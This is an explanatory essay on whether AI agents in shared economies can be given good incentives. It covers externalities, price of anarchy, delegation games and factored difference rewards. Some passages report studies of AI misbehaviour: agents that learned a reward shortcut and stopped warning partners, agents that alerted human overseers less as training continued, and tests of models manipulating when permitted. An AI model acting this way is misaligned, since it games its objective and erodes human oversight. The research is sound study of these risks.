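# Can AI agents in a shared economy be given consistently good incentives?

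## What is an economy of AI agents, and what would good incentives in it be?

An economy of AI agents is a group of AI systems that trade with or bid against one another, or work for shared rewards. Small ones already exist. Programmers run several coding agents that split a job, and on retail platforms one seller's pricing software reacts to another's. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys what economists know about such groups and raises more questions than it answers, partly because models of human markets may not predict what AI agents do.

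Each agent in such a group responds to its own payoff. Nobody chooses the combined result, and it may be one that nobody wants, even when every agent works exactly as its maker intended. Researchers who study incentives ask whether someone can arrange the payoffs so that what is good for each agent is also good for the group, and how reliable that arrangement would be. Economists developed much of the theory before today's AI, for employees, bidders and firms.

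### Agents, principals and rewards

An *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions to earn a reward or follow an instruction, such as a program that finds and books a cheap flight. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, in this case the traveller. A *reward* is a score that depends on what the agent does, such as one point for every euro the program saves on the usual fare. The *global objective*, written G, measures how well a whole group of agents does. For a fleet of delivery robots, G might be the number of parcels delivered by evening.

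Rewards rarely capture everything the principal cares about. The flight program, for example, might pick a departure at four in the morning with two changes. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone rewards in place of what they really want. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example from the AI industry's pricing. Customers want good answers, but many pay by the token, the short chunk of text in which language models read and write, so a wordy answer can earn more than a concise one. Goodhart's law is the usual name for the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people reward it. Hadfield and Koh liken a reward to a contract, which also can't cover every contingency. Because modern training also leaves an agent's inner workings opaque, its designer cannot be sure what it has ended up pursuing.

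Another problem is *moral hazard*: when the principal cannot see how hard the agent works, the agent is tempted to skimp on effort. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen give the example of a group project in which the professor sees only the finished work and gives every student the same grade, so a student who leaves the work to the others may be better off. For an AI agent, the effort is mostly computation.

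### A crowded server

Suppose a server gives each of x agents a throughput of 10 − x jobs per minute, for a total of x(10 − x). One agent alone gets 9, and two agents get 8 each. Agents arrive one at a time, and each joins if it would get any throughput.

| Users | Throughput each | Total | Gain to the last arrival | Loss to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 4 |
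| 6 | 4 | 24 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Total throughput peaks at 25, with five users. A sixth agent would still get a throughput of 4, so it joins. This slows the other five agents by 1 each, so the group gains 4 and loses 5. That loss of 5 is an *externality*, an effect of one agent's action on others that its own reward leaves out. The seventh, eighth and ninth agents join for the same reason. Joining stops at nine users, because a tenth would get nothing, and by then the total has fallen to 9.

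Nine users on the server form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. An agent that left would go from a throughput of 1 to 0, and an agent that joined would get 0. A Nash equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and this one is bad for all nine agents, since each would get nearly 2.8 if they could share a total throughput of 25. Smarter agents would not improve the outcome, because they would only notice the free places sooner.

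To do better, someone has to change the rules. Economists call a rule that turns agents' reports and actions into outcomes and payments a *mechanism*. A sealed-bid auction, for example, turns bids into a winner and a price. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if each agent does best by reporting truthfully and acting as asked. Suppose the highest bidder wins an auction but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder that values the item at 10 can do no better than to bid 10, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does. *Budget balance* requires that payments among the agents add up to what the group has produced, with no outside money put in and none taken out. Three agents that finish a job worth 90 dollars would then receive 90 dollars between them.

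A rule that admitted the five agents with the most urgent work to the server would depend on the agents to report how urgent their work is. They would all claim an emergency unless the rule were incentive compatible.

### One designer or many owners

Who could change the rules depends on who owns the agents. In a *designed economy*, one designer sets the rewards of all the agents for one overall purpose. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes such a team of language models. Its developers train every agent on a single collective result and give no separate credit to individuals, so whatever raises one agent's reward raises everyone's. *Credit assignment*, working out how much credit each agent's action deserves for a shared result, remains difficult. Most researchers have regarded a team reward as a weak signal for the individual agent and have supplemented it, for instance with a difference reward,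 which is based on what the agent's own action contributed to G. But *Avalon-M1* points to tests on the game StarCraft in which agents that learned from the team reward alone did as well as agents given more detailed individual credit.

In an *open market*, agents serve different principals, and no one sets all their rewards. Anthropic's *Project Deal* was a small example, a week-long classified market for employees in the company's San Francisco office. Its model Claude interviewed people about what they might sell or buy, then traded for them. Each person's agent had 100 dollars to spend. The agents struck 186 deals, and the employees afterwards handed over the real goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Every extra dollar that an agent won for its seller was paid by a colleague. But a single company had trained all the agents, which made the market less open; only their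 owners and instructions differed.

Results about one setting may not apply to the other. If one company owned all nine agents on the crowded server, it could withdraw four of them and raise its total throughput from 9 to 25. If nine people each owned one, any owner who withdrew would lose a throughput of 1 and gain nothing. Owners in an open market also have private information, which the designer of a team may not need to ask for, and they can refuse to take part in a mechanism they dislike.

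Owners can also choose their agents' goals based on how rivals will respond. Hadfield and Koh draw on the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a principal may benefit from bargaining through a delegate who is less desperate for a deal than the principal is. There are limits to how far this can go with human delegates, but the owner of an AI agent can in theory choose its temperament. If all the owners choose stubborn agents, deals that would have profited both sides fall through. A proof that assumes a designer is free to set every reward doesn't apply here, because each owner will set whatever reward suits that owner.

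Guarantees for open markets don't automatically carry over to other settings, either. The best known is the first welfare theorem, which Hadfield and Koh use as their benchmark in the September 2025 version of the chapter. Under its assumptions, self-interested trade at competitive prices leads to an outcome in which no one can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The theorem gives no such assurance for a team of agents with one shared reward and no prices, or for the crowded server, where nobody pays for the delay they cause.

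A firm that runs its own agents looks like a designed economy. Hadfield and Koh suggest that such a firm could write rewards that give its agents no reason to shirk, but they add that opaque agents may be harder to control than human staff. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen observe that the firm usually rents the underlying model from a provider, which profits when it charges more or uses less compute, so the provider, as a second principal, may also influence what the agent does.

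### What can an incentive be for a language model?

So far we have treated an agent's reward as a number that the agent tries to raise. For a language model, "reward" can mean two different things. The first is a score used in training. The developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The scoring stops when training ends, but the behaviour it produced remains. The second is a payoff described in the model's instructions. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, for example, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tell a model that it pays 10 credits of upkeep per round and that the platform will shut it down if its balance drops below zero. Reading this does not change the model's parameters.

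Economists pay their human subjects real money for the same purpose. A model cannot receive money, and Perrault and Wilder remark that it is unclear whether it would want any if it had a bank account. Researchers can rely on the model to play the role, or train it to prefer having more of a fictitious currency. Perrault and Wilder consider it unresolved which approach gives sounder conclusions.

Promising AI models a payoff often has no effect. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) offered 23 models money for correct answers on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and found no detectable change in accuracy. This evidence is limited because the models already got 100% of the additions right, which left no room for improvement, and they probably lacked the ability rather than the motive to solve the hardest puzzles.

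Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when doing so would bring about an outcome they prefer. They asked seven models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or another, and worked out each model's ranking. Then they set writing and translation tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's text won a competition. Texts written for an outcome high in the model's own ranking beat texts written for a low one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to do better, because texts written after a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of their comparisons. The models did write worse when winning would have funded something harmful.

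Choices between actions are different. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a text game about hidden effort. An agent can answer an easy question of its own for 0.35 points, or give up k points to uncover a danger that threatens its partner. In one version, the partner follows a script, and uncovering the danger earns the team 1 point, of which the agent receives a share α. The agent gains by helping only if α is greater than 0.35 + k. If k is 0.10 and α is 30%, the agent loses 0.15 points by helping, while the team as a whole gains 0.55.

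OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched from helping to not helping at almost exactly the share given by this sum, with an average error of 0.013. Anthropic's Fable 5 answered questions about the payoffs perfectly but still helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping left it worse off. In the full version of the game, which has no scripted partner, Fable 5 instead stopped helping well before helping became a net loss for the pair.

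In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) propose a general rule, based on six environments, that incentives change agents' behaviour when they are built into a task's payoffs, but not when they are sentences that merely restate the goal. A penalty deducted from an agent's earnings when it lied about its valuation is an example of the first kind, and "you are graded on accuracy" is an example of the second. The overall pattern is plausible and fits the other results, but the rule is too simple. It relies on comparing effect sizes across tasks that the paper elsewhere describes as not directly comparable. In the email-sorting task, two of the six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4, also responded to the sentence restating the goal about as strongly as to explicit permission to manipulate.

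Market prices and fees are part of an agent's payoffs, so they will probably influence many agents, but how much they influence a given model has to be measured. A Nash equilibrium computed from the stated payoffs predicts the behavior of agents that follow those payoffs, which Fable 5 did not do when paired with a scripted partner.

### Three senses of "consistently good"

Incentives are *good across agents* when no agent gains by harming the whole. The server with nine users fails this condition, since four of them profit from being there even though G would be better without them.

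They can also be *good across situations*, meaning that private gain and group gain agree in every state of the world and for every kind of agent. Suppose the server has a fast mode that gives each user 20 − x jobs per minute. Nine agents can now join without harm, because the total keeps rising until there are ten. A limit of five users, which was right before, would now hold the group to 75 jobs per minute when it could have 100.

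Malenfant found a subtler failure. An automatic method for rewriting prompts raised the team success of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from 22.2% to 100%, but the agents had almost stopped warning each other. They had learned that the dangerous option always had the highest visible value. When Malenfant changed the game to break this pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option became the dangerous one, it fell to zero. The kind of agent matters just as much. Perrault and Wilder point out that an agent may help its own copies because it cares about the group, or only because the copies happen to share its goals. Observers can't tell these motives apart until the copies' interests diverge, when an agent that merely shared the copies' goals should stop helping.

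Finally, incentives can be *good over time*, meaning they stay good as agents learn, new agents enter and the population grows. In its slow mode, the server has good incentives as long as only five agents exist, because each arrival adds more than it takes away. With a sixth agent, the incentives are no longer good, even though the rules haven't changed.

A model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh summarise, considers an extreme case of entry, in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. A few "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than one for one. If buyers cannot perfectly tell mutants from ordinary machines, prices no longer allocate resources correctly. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants take over, machines produce only machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

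## If every agent serves its own user faithfully, does the whole do well?

Mutant machines, skimped effort and misleading proxies are all faults in an agent or in its reward. But the example of the nine users on a crowded server suggests that the group can still do badly even if every agent is faithful, meaning that it wants exactly what its principal wants and always picks the best action available. How much the group loses depends on how the agents' actions affect one another, which economists have studied for a century using road traffic as an example.

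### Two roads

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Many drivers have to get from one town to another by one of two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it, so it is quick when nearly empty and takes an hour when everyone is on it. Each driver has a navigation agent that finds the fastest route.

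As long as any agent is on the wide road, x is below 1 and the narrow road is faster, so in equilibrium all the agents take the narrow road and each trip takes an hour.

The average journey time is x² + (1 − x) hours, which is lowest when x is 1/2. Half the drivers then take an hour and the other half take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. Nobody is worse off than in the equilibrium, but the split doesn't last, because any agent using the wide road could save its driver half an hour by switching.

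The *price of anarchy* is the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. Here it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. *When Competition Helps* (2025) credits the idea to the computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos later proved that it never exceeds 4/3 in any road network, however complicated, if the delay on each road rises in a straight line with traffic. In such networks, selfish routing adds at most a third to the total delay under perfect planning.

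This reassurance no longer holds when delays rise more steeply. If the narrow road takes x⁴ hours, drivers still average an hour at equilibrium, but the best possible average is about 0.465 hours, so the price of anarchy is 2.15. With x¹⁰⁰ it is about 18, and it grows without limit as the exponent rises. Delays at a server close to its capacity tend to rise more like those on the steep road than those on the straight-line one.

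The worst cases are fragile, however. Drivers in Pigou's equilibrium have no reason to prefer the narrow road, because both roads take an hour. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) cites a similar result that in resource-sharing games with the worst possible loss, agents are indifferent between their equilibrium choices and their choices in the best outcome. If Pigou's wide road took an hour and a quarter, drivers would prefer the narrow one, and the price of anarchy would fall to 1.16. So the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 for straight-line delays, and many real networks will probably do better.

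The average travel time also depends on how many companies run the agents. A single company that routed every car to minimise its customers' average time would split the cars evenly between the two roads, for an average of 3/4 of an hour. If two companies each routed half the cars, each would ignore the delay it caused the other's customers. Two thirds of the cars would end up on the narrow road, and the average would rise to 7/9 of an hour, or about 0.78. With ten equal companies it would be about 0.92. *When Competition Helps* studies how several competing planners of this kind could reach the best flow. But a planner that keeps some customers on the slow road for the good of the rest does not serve each of them faithfully.

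### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) presents a general model of agents that act for different principals. Each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Every combination of their actions gives a payoff to each agent and each principal, and an agent's payoff may differ from its principal's.

In their example, two self-driving cars choose between the autobahn and a road along the beachfront. A car gets 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront, minus 3 if both cars take the autobahn or minus 2 if both take the beachfront. Suppose each passenger gets the same payoff as their car. The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If one took the beachfront instead, they would get 6 and 2, an average of 4.

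Such a game can go wrong because an agent fails to act as its principal would like (a control problem) or because the agents work badly together (a cooperation problem). Either problem can come from what the agents want (alignment) or how well they pursue it (capability), so the paper uses four measures, each from 0 to 1.

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | How close an agent comes to its best reply to the others |
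| Collective | How closely the agents' preferences match one another's | How far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards the best average payoff |

To measure individual alignment (IA), Sourbut and colleagues put the agent's and the principal's payoffs on a common scale by subtracting a constant and dividing by their overall size. IA is 1 minus half the distance between the rescaled payoffs. It is 1 if the agent and principal have the same preferences over all outcomes and gambles between them, and 0 if their preferences are opposite. Individual capability (IC) is the share of the available range that an agent secures. If an agent could get anything from 0 to 10, given what the others do, and it gets 8, its IC is 0.8.

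Collective alignment (CA) is 1 minus the average distance between each agent's rescaled payoffs and those of the group, with more weight on agents that have stronger preferences. It reaches 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences. Collective capability (CC) is modelled on the price of anarchy. For agents that make no individual mistakes, CC is 0 if their average payoff equals that of their worst Nash equilibrium (3 for the two cars) and 1 if it equals the best possible average (4). The score is the same whether they reach that payoff through communication, shared norms or binding contracts.

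The main theorem limits L, the amount by which the principals' average payoff falls short of the best they could have had:

L ≤ (4K/n) × Σ sᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(E − F) + (1 − CC)(B − E)] + R

n is the number of principals, sᵢ is the strength of principal i's preferences, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. B is the agents' best possible average payoff, E is their average payoff in their worst equilibrium, and F is the lowest average payoff they could get with mistakes of the size they actually make. r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units, and R is a remainder for cases where no single conversion rate fits everyone.

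If every agent is faithful, IA is 1 and F equals E, so the limit shrinks to r(1 − CC)(B − E) + R. For the two cars, r is 1 and R is 0, so cars that don't cooperate at all can lose at most 1, and they do lose 1.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that this remaining loss can come arbitrarily close to the whole range of payoffs when faithful agents play a game with two players, two actions each and a single equilibrium. For example, suppose two agents in a prisoner's dilemma get 99 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 100 and its partner gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each instead of 99.

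Nearly identical preferences don't prevent this. The paper proves that collective alignment can approach 1 while the loss also approaches its maximum. The traveller's dilemma, a puzzle in game theory, is an example. Two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, whoever named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other gets 2 less. The agents agree almost entirely that high numbers are better, but each gains by going one below the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

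Even if agents cooperate perfectly, their principals may not get the best total. Suppose plan X is worth 10 to Ana and nothing to Ben, while plan Y is worth 4 to Ben and nothing to Ana. If Ben's agent counts his 4 as 20, the agents will maximise their own total by choosing Y, and the principals will get 4 instead of 10. Yet both agents rank the plans as their principals do, and neither principal could gain without the other losing. To avoid this, the agents need a fair way to compare one person's gains with another's, which they don't get from being faithful to a single person.

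Some losses come from the conflict itself. Both passengers would like an empty autobahn, worth 6 to each, but no amount of skill can give it to both. The paper's second bound is that the gap between the ideal average, 6, and the best attainable average, 4, is at most proportional to 1 − CA.

If the principals' interests coincide and their agents share them, this gap closes and the remainder R disappears, because the outcome that is best for one is best for all. A designed economy with one team reward meets this condition. But the agents can still settle on the wrong equilibrium. Two agents that exchange files might get 10 each if both use a new format, 1 each if both use the old one, and nothing if they differ. If both use the old format, neither gains by switching alone. Agents can also make mistakes, and Sourbut and colleagues show that in some games even very small individual errors can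 take a group from its ideal payoff almost to its worst.

Their experiments used randomly generated games rather than AI systems. They varied one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9. At each step, they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the paper attributes to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the theoretical limits became looser.

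The researchers also tried to estimate the measures from a sample of outcomes in 100 random games of various sizes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. Someone who only sees agents working together can't tell how well each would do alone, and vice versa. So a company that tests its shopping agent with one customer at a time will learn little about how it behaves among other agents.

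### The cost of reaching agreement

Agents with a common purpose may still disagree about what serves it. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) calculated how much they would have to communicate to agree. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and private information, exchange messages about the scores they expect, and update their beliefs. They agree when, for every objective, the scores any two agents expect differ by at most ε, with a probability above 1 − δ.

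Nayebi proves that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of communication needs at least

Ω(M N² log(1/ε)) bits,

where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". Twice as many objectives double the bound, and twice as many agents quadruple it. Precision is cheap by comparison, since halving ε adds only one more multiple of M N². The square is unsurprising, because N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs and the definition requires every pair to agree. If the AI agents only had to agree with one human and not with each other, there would be just N − 1 pairs to reconcile.

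Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that designers should settle on a short list of objectives. With 1,000 agents, 100 objectives, an ε of 0.01 and a constant of 1, though, the formula gives only about 83 megabytes, which computers can exchange in seconds. It would be a serious burden for 1,000 people, who would each have to answer over 600,000 yes-or-no questions. The bound becomes enormous even for machines if nearly every state of the world needs its own objective, since a world with just 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states.

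For narrower classes of communication methods, Nayebi proves higher bounds, including Ω(M N² [Dν + log(1/ε)]), where D is the number of states in the smallest task and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. Agreement is still possible in principle. Given unlimited computing power, Nayebi's procedure reaches it within O(M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages, where D is now the number of states in the largest task. For agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling, the procedure's running time can grow exponentially with D.

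The agents in this model are honest, and no outsider interferes with them. In the basic version, they also reason perfectly and lose no messages. Nayebi chose these assumptions deliberately, arguing that whatever is hard for such agents will be at least as hard for real ones. But the bound describes a worst case, and typical objectives may need much less communication. The agents could also all agree on a wrong score.

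For an economy of agents, the model's biggest omission is conflict of interest, since no agent in it can gain at another's expense. Pigou's drivers could agree exactly on how long the narrow road takes and still all take it. Nayebi's result describes a burden on agents that adds to the losses from conflicting interests.

### The case for competition

Many economists would object that traffic jams and prisoner's dilemmas are a biased sample of what happens when everyone pursues their own interests. Competing bakers can feed people without caring about one another or agreeing about what bread is for. Prices replace much of the talking that Nayebi's agents do, because buyers only have to compare prices with their own wants and don't need to know anyone else's.

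By the first welfare theorem, if people trade until supply equals demand at the going prices, no rearrangement of the same goods can make one person better off without making someone else worse off. To see why, suppose a rearrangement made Ana better off and nobody worse off. Ana's new basket must cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least what they spent, or they could have bought it and had money left for something else they wanted. The new baskets together would therefore cost more than the old ones, which is impossible because they contain the same goods at the same prices.

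Each step of the proof depends on a condition. Everything that people care about must have a price. Ana's welfare must depend only on her own basket, so there can be no externalities. She must know what she is buying and have no power to shift prices. There must also always be something that people want a little more of. Even then, the theorem only rules out waste, and an outcome in which one person owns everything can involve no waste.

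AI agents may bring markets closer to some of these conditions. Hadfield and Koh expect them to reduce the cost of trading, because they can research products and check prices by themselves. A faithful agent that can read every contract should also have better information than its user about what it is buying.

Agent markets will probably violate the no-externalities condition more often than any other, because agents share many networks and websites, just as they share the crowded server. Pigou's roads violate it too, since drivers pay nothing for space on the narrow road. A toll worth half an hour of a driver's time would lead drivers to split evenly between the two roads.

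Price-taking is also in doubt. A seller's agent that watches its rivals and reprices within seconds can work out that they will respond to its prices, and in some experiments language-model sellers have kept prices high together. Agents could make information better or worse. They are good at comparing published offers, but an owner may find it hard to check what an agent has done. Hadfield and Koh add that agents could be biased towards certain marketplaces, or that third parties could manipulate their choices, in which case prices would no longer reflect what people want. That would be a failure of faithfulness, whereas shared resources and market power cause trouble even when every agent is faithful. There is no reason to think that agents will change people's desire for more.

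The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when a market fails one condition for efficiency, meeting more of the others may make it worse. Suppose half of Pigou's drivers have never heard of the narrow road. They spend an hour on the wide road while the other half spend 30 minutes on the narrow one, and this happens to give the lowest possible average time. Then everyone gets a faithful navigation agent that tells them about the narrow road. They all take it, and the trip now takes everyone an hour. Those who already knew the road lose half an hour each, and the rest gain nothing.

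## Can a designer reward each agent so that its gain is always the group's gain?

Someone who designs a whole team of agents decides what each agent wants, and so can design its reward from the start to subtract any harm it does to the others. A road authority can't choose what drivers want, so it can only charge them a toll for the harm they do to other drivers.

Wolpert and Tumer, two researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, turned this into a general design problem in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999). They asked which private rewards would lead a large group of learning agents to a high G, with little central control and no detailed model of the system. In one example, the agents are a fleet of planetary exploration vehicles, and G measures the quality of the scientific data. They note that the designer sets the agents' whole "psychology" and so doesn't need auctions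 or similar mechanisms to get honest answers. Money is also optional, because trading for money is just one way to link the agents' rewards, and it raises some global objectives while lowering others.

### Factored and learnable rewards

Let z stand for the actions of all the agents together, and gᵢ(z) for agent i's private reward. The reward is *factored* if

gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′)

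for every z and z′ that differ only in agent i's action. An agent with a factored reward never gains by a change that lowers G. If all the rewards are factored, the best outcome for the group is also a Nash equilibrium, since no agent can raise G from there on its own.

A weaker condition is that whatever benefits every agent at once should also benefit the group. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) point out that any rewards that add up to G meet this condition, but the result can still be very poor. For example, the users' throughputs on the crowded server add up to G, yet nine agents still join.

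An agent that learns by trial and error must also be able to tell what its own actions do to its reward. Wolpert and colleagues call this *learnability* and define it as

λᵢ = (sensitivity of gᵢ to agent i's action) / (sensitivity of gᵢ to everyone else's actions).

Each sensitivity is the size of a gradient, the rate at which the reward changes as those actions change. If the reward depends only on the agent's own action, the denominator is zero and learnability is infinite. Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* later defines learnability as a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the difference in expected reward between two of the agent's actions divided by the typical random variation in that reward.

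When every agent receives the group's reward, an agent in a larger team needs more trials to learn that its own work raises that reward. Suppose each of n agents either finishes a job or doesn't, and everyone's reward is G, the number of finished jobs. An agent that finishes its job raises its reward by 1. If each of the others finishes independently with probability 1/2, their results shift the reward by a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/2, which is 1 in a team of five, 5 in a team of 101 and 50 in a team of 10,001. An agent in the largest team would need about 2,500 times as many trials as one in the smallest to detect the effect of its own work equally clearly.

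### Four rewards compared

| Reward | What agent i receives | Factored? | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own output | What it produces itself | Not in general | Often high |
| Team reward | G | Yes | Low in large teams |
| Difference reward | G minus what G would have been had agent i taken a fixed default action | Yes | Usually much higher |
| Aristocrat reward | G minus the average of G over agent i's possible actions | Yes | The highest for a reward of this form, under mild approximations |

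Wolpert and Tumer call the difference reward "wonderful life utility", after Frank Capra's film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. The aristocrat reward compares what an agent did with what it would do on average, weighting each action by how likely the agent is to choose it.

The last two rewards both have the form gᵢ(z) = G(z) − D, where D may depend on the other agents' actions but not on agent i's. Every reward of this form is factored, and the proof takes two lines:

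If z and z′ differ only in agent i's action, D is the same in both.
Therefore gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′) = G(z) − G(z′).

Subtracting D leaves the reward just as sensitive to the agent's own action. But it removes most of the other agents' effect on the reward, because most of that effect is in both G and D and cancels. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* explains the higher learnability this way. In the example of the n jobs, the other agents' effect cancels completely, so an agent's difference reward is 1 if it finishes its job and 0 if it doesn't, however large the team.

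On the crowded server, G is x(10 − x), and the natural default is to stay away. Without one of its x users, the server would have x − 1 users with a throughput of 11 − x each. The difference reward for being on the server is therefore

x(10 − x) − (x − 1)(11 − x) = 11 − 2x.

This reward is the agent's own throughput minus the externality. The fifth user gets 1 and joins, but a sixth would get −1 and stays away, so joining stops at the optimum. If the server switches to its fast mode, G becomes x(20 − x) and the same rule gives 21 − 2x, which is positive up to the tenth user. The designer doesn't have to change the limit by hand, as long as the reward is computed from the current G.

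The aristocrat reward leads to the same decisions. An agent that joins half the time receives −1/2 for joining as the sixth user and +1/2 for staying away.

A reward can be both factored and infinitely learnable only if each agent's best action is the same whatever the others do, as with the n jobs. In the server example, an infinitely learnable reward for joining would be the same whoever else is on the server. But joining raises G when there are four other users and lowers it when there are five, so a factored reward has to depend on the others. Tumer and Wolpert conclude that a designer generally has to trade one property against the other.

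Difference rewards don't divide up what the group has produced. When five agents use the server, they get 1 each, or 5 in total, while G is 25. Under the team reward they would get 25 each, or 125 in total. The mismatch hardly matters when rewards are points in a training run, but it does when they are money, as a theorem by the economist Bengt Holmström shows.

### A bar with 168 customers

Wolpert and colleagues tested three of these rewards on a version of the El Farol problem, economist W. Brian Arthur's puzzle about attendance at a popular bar. Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to visit. A night with y visitors is worth y × e^(−y/6) to the group. This value peaks at six visitors because the bar is dull when empty and unpleasant when packed. With six visitors on each of the seven nights, only 42 agents would fit. Each agent learns only from the rewards it got on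 the nights it picked in earlier weeks.

In one version of the experiment, all seven nights counted equally. The table shows the outcomes of typical runs after 2,000 weeks.

| Reward | Attendance | Average weekly value to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the night's value | Spread evenly over the week | 3.25 |
| Team reward | In between | 6.01 |
| Difference reward | Six agents on each of six nights, 132 on the seventh | 13.05 |

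Agents with the team reward reached the optimum, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward. In a second version, where only one night had any value, they took 1,250 weeks, about five times as long as agents with the difference reward. Agents that received an equal share of their night's value did badly in both versions and got worse with time. When only one night has value, even a tiny share of that value is more than an agent can get on any other night, so they all choose that night and the overcrowding destroys its value.

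These results fit the theory. Wolpert and colleagues calculated that the difference reward was about 11 times as learnable as the team reward. In the version with one valuable night, the team reward worked well for small groups and worse for larger ones, while group size barely affected how well the difference reward worked. Agents also needed less information under the difference reward, since each only had to know the attendance on its own night.

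The 132 agents on the seventh night help the group by staying there. Each agent's difference reward is almost zero, but it would become negative if the agent moved to a night that already has its six visitors. The rewards ignore fairness because G does. The agents' human owners might object to this, although the software agents themselves won't.

The bar is an artificial problem with a simple formula for G, but the same researchers found similar gains in other problems. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had 20 agents pack one item each into as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, 72% of the runs with difference rewards were within one bin of the best result, compared with none with the team reward. Tumer and Wolpert gave each agent a faulty sensor and let it decide whether to include the sensor in a set whose errors should cancel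 out. The aristocrat reward did best, and with 1,000 agents it beat a simple search by a factor of up to twenty.

### What the designer has to know

The designer must be able to compute G, and anything that G leaves out will be missing from factored rewards too. This may have happened in *Avalon-M1*, where training never rewarded agents for reporting problems to people outside the team. In tests, the agents kept refusing to do harm throughout training, and at least 99% of those asked to sign a doctored safety report declined. But in two of three scenarios, an attempted takeover and a cyberattack, they alerted human overseers less and less as training continued. *Avalon-M1* suggests that the missing reward caused this decline, though its experiments don't isolate the cause.

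A difference reward also requires knowing what G would have been in a situation that never happened. In the server example this takes one line of algebra, but it's harder when agents react to each other. Suppose a planner writes a plan and a coder turns it into a program, which earns 10 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The program works only when the plan is good. A careless designer might calculate the planner's reward by replacing the plan with a blank page but leaving the program unchanged. The program would then earn the same amount as before, so the planner's difference reward would be zero whether its plan was good or bad, even though the plan determined whether the program worked.

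The mistake is that the subtracted term now depends on the planner's action through the coder, so the two-line proof no longer applies. Wolpert and colleagues avoid this by replacing everything the agent's action influenced, here both the plan and the program. Any fixed replacement keeps the reward factored, even an unrealistic one, so they don't need to work out how events would have unfolded. But they do need to know what the action influenced.

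The choice of default also matters, because it affects how fast agents learn. In one experiment by Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, agents chose music formats, and "owns every format" was a far better default than "owns none".

### Stuck on the parcels

Even when G and the counterfactuals are exact, factored rewards can leave a group in a poor equilibrium, like the two agents that kept using the old file format. Suppose two warehouse robots can each either sort parcels, which earns the group 3 per robot, or go to a heavy crate. Moving the crate earns the group 10 but takes both robots.

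| | B sorts parcels | B goes to the crate |
|---|---|---|
| A sorts parcels | G = 6 | G = 3 |
| A goes to the crate | G = 3 | G = 10 |

If both robots sort parcels, each has a difference reward of 6 − 3 = 3, taking idleness as the default. If one goes to the crate alone, G falls to 3, the same as if it had stayed idle, so its reward falls to zero. Neither robot switches, and the group earns 6 instead of 10. No increase in the crate's value would make either robot switch alone.

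The team reward and the aristocrat reward don't help, because all factored rewards rank an agent's options the same way and therefore have the same equilibria of this kind. Such an equilibrium guarantees only that no agent can improve G by itself. Tumer and Wolpert compare it to a point on a map that is the highest along each axis, though there may be higher ground diagonally. To leave the equilibrium, the robots have to move together, by agreement or by luck. Learning agents often try random actions at first, which gives them some chance of meeting at the crate.

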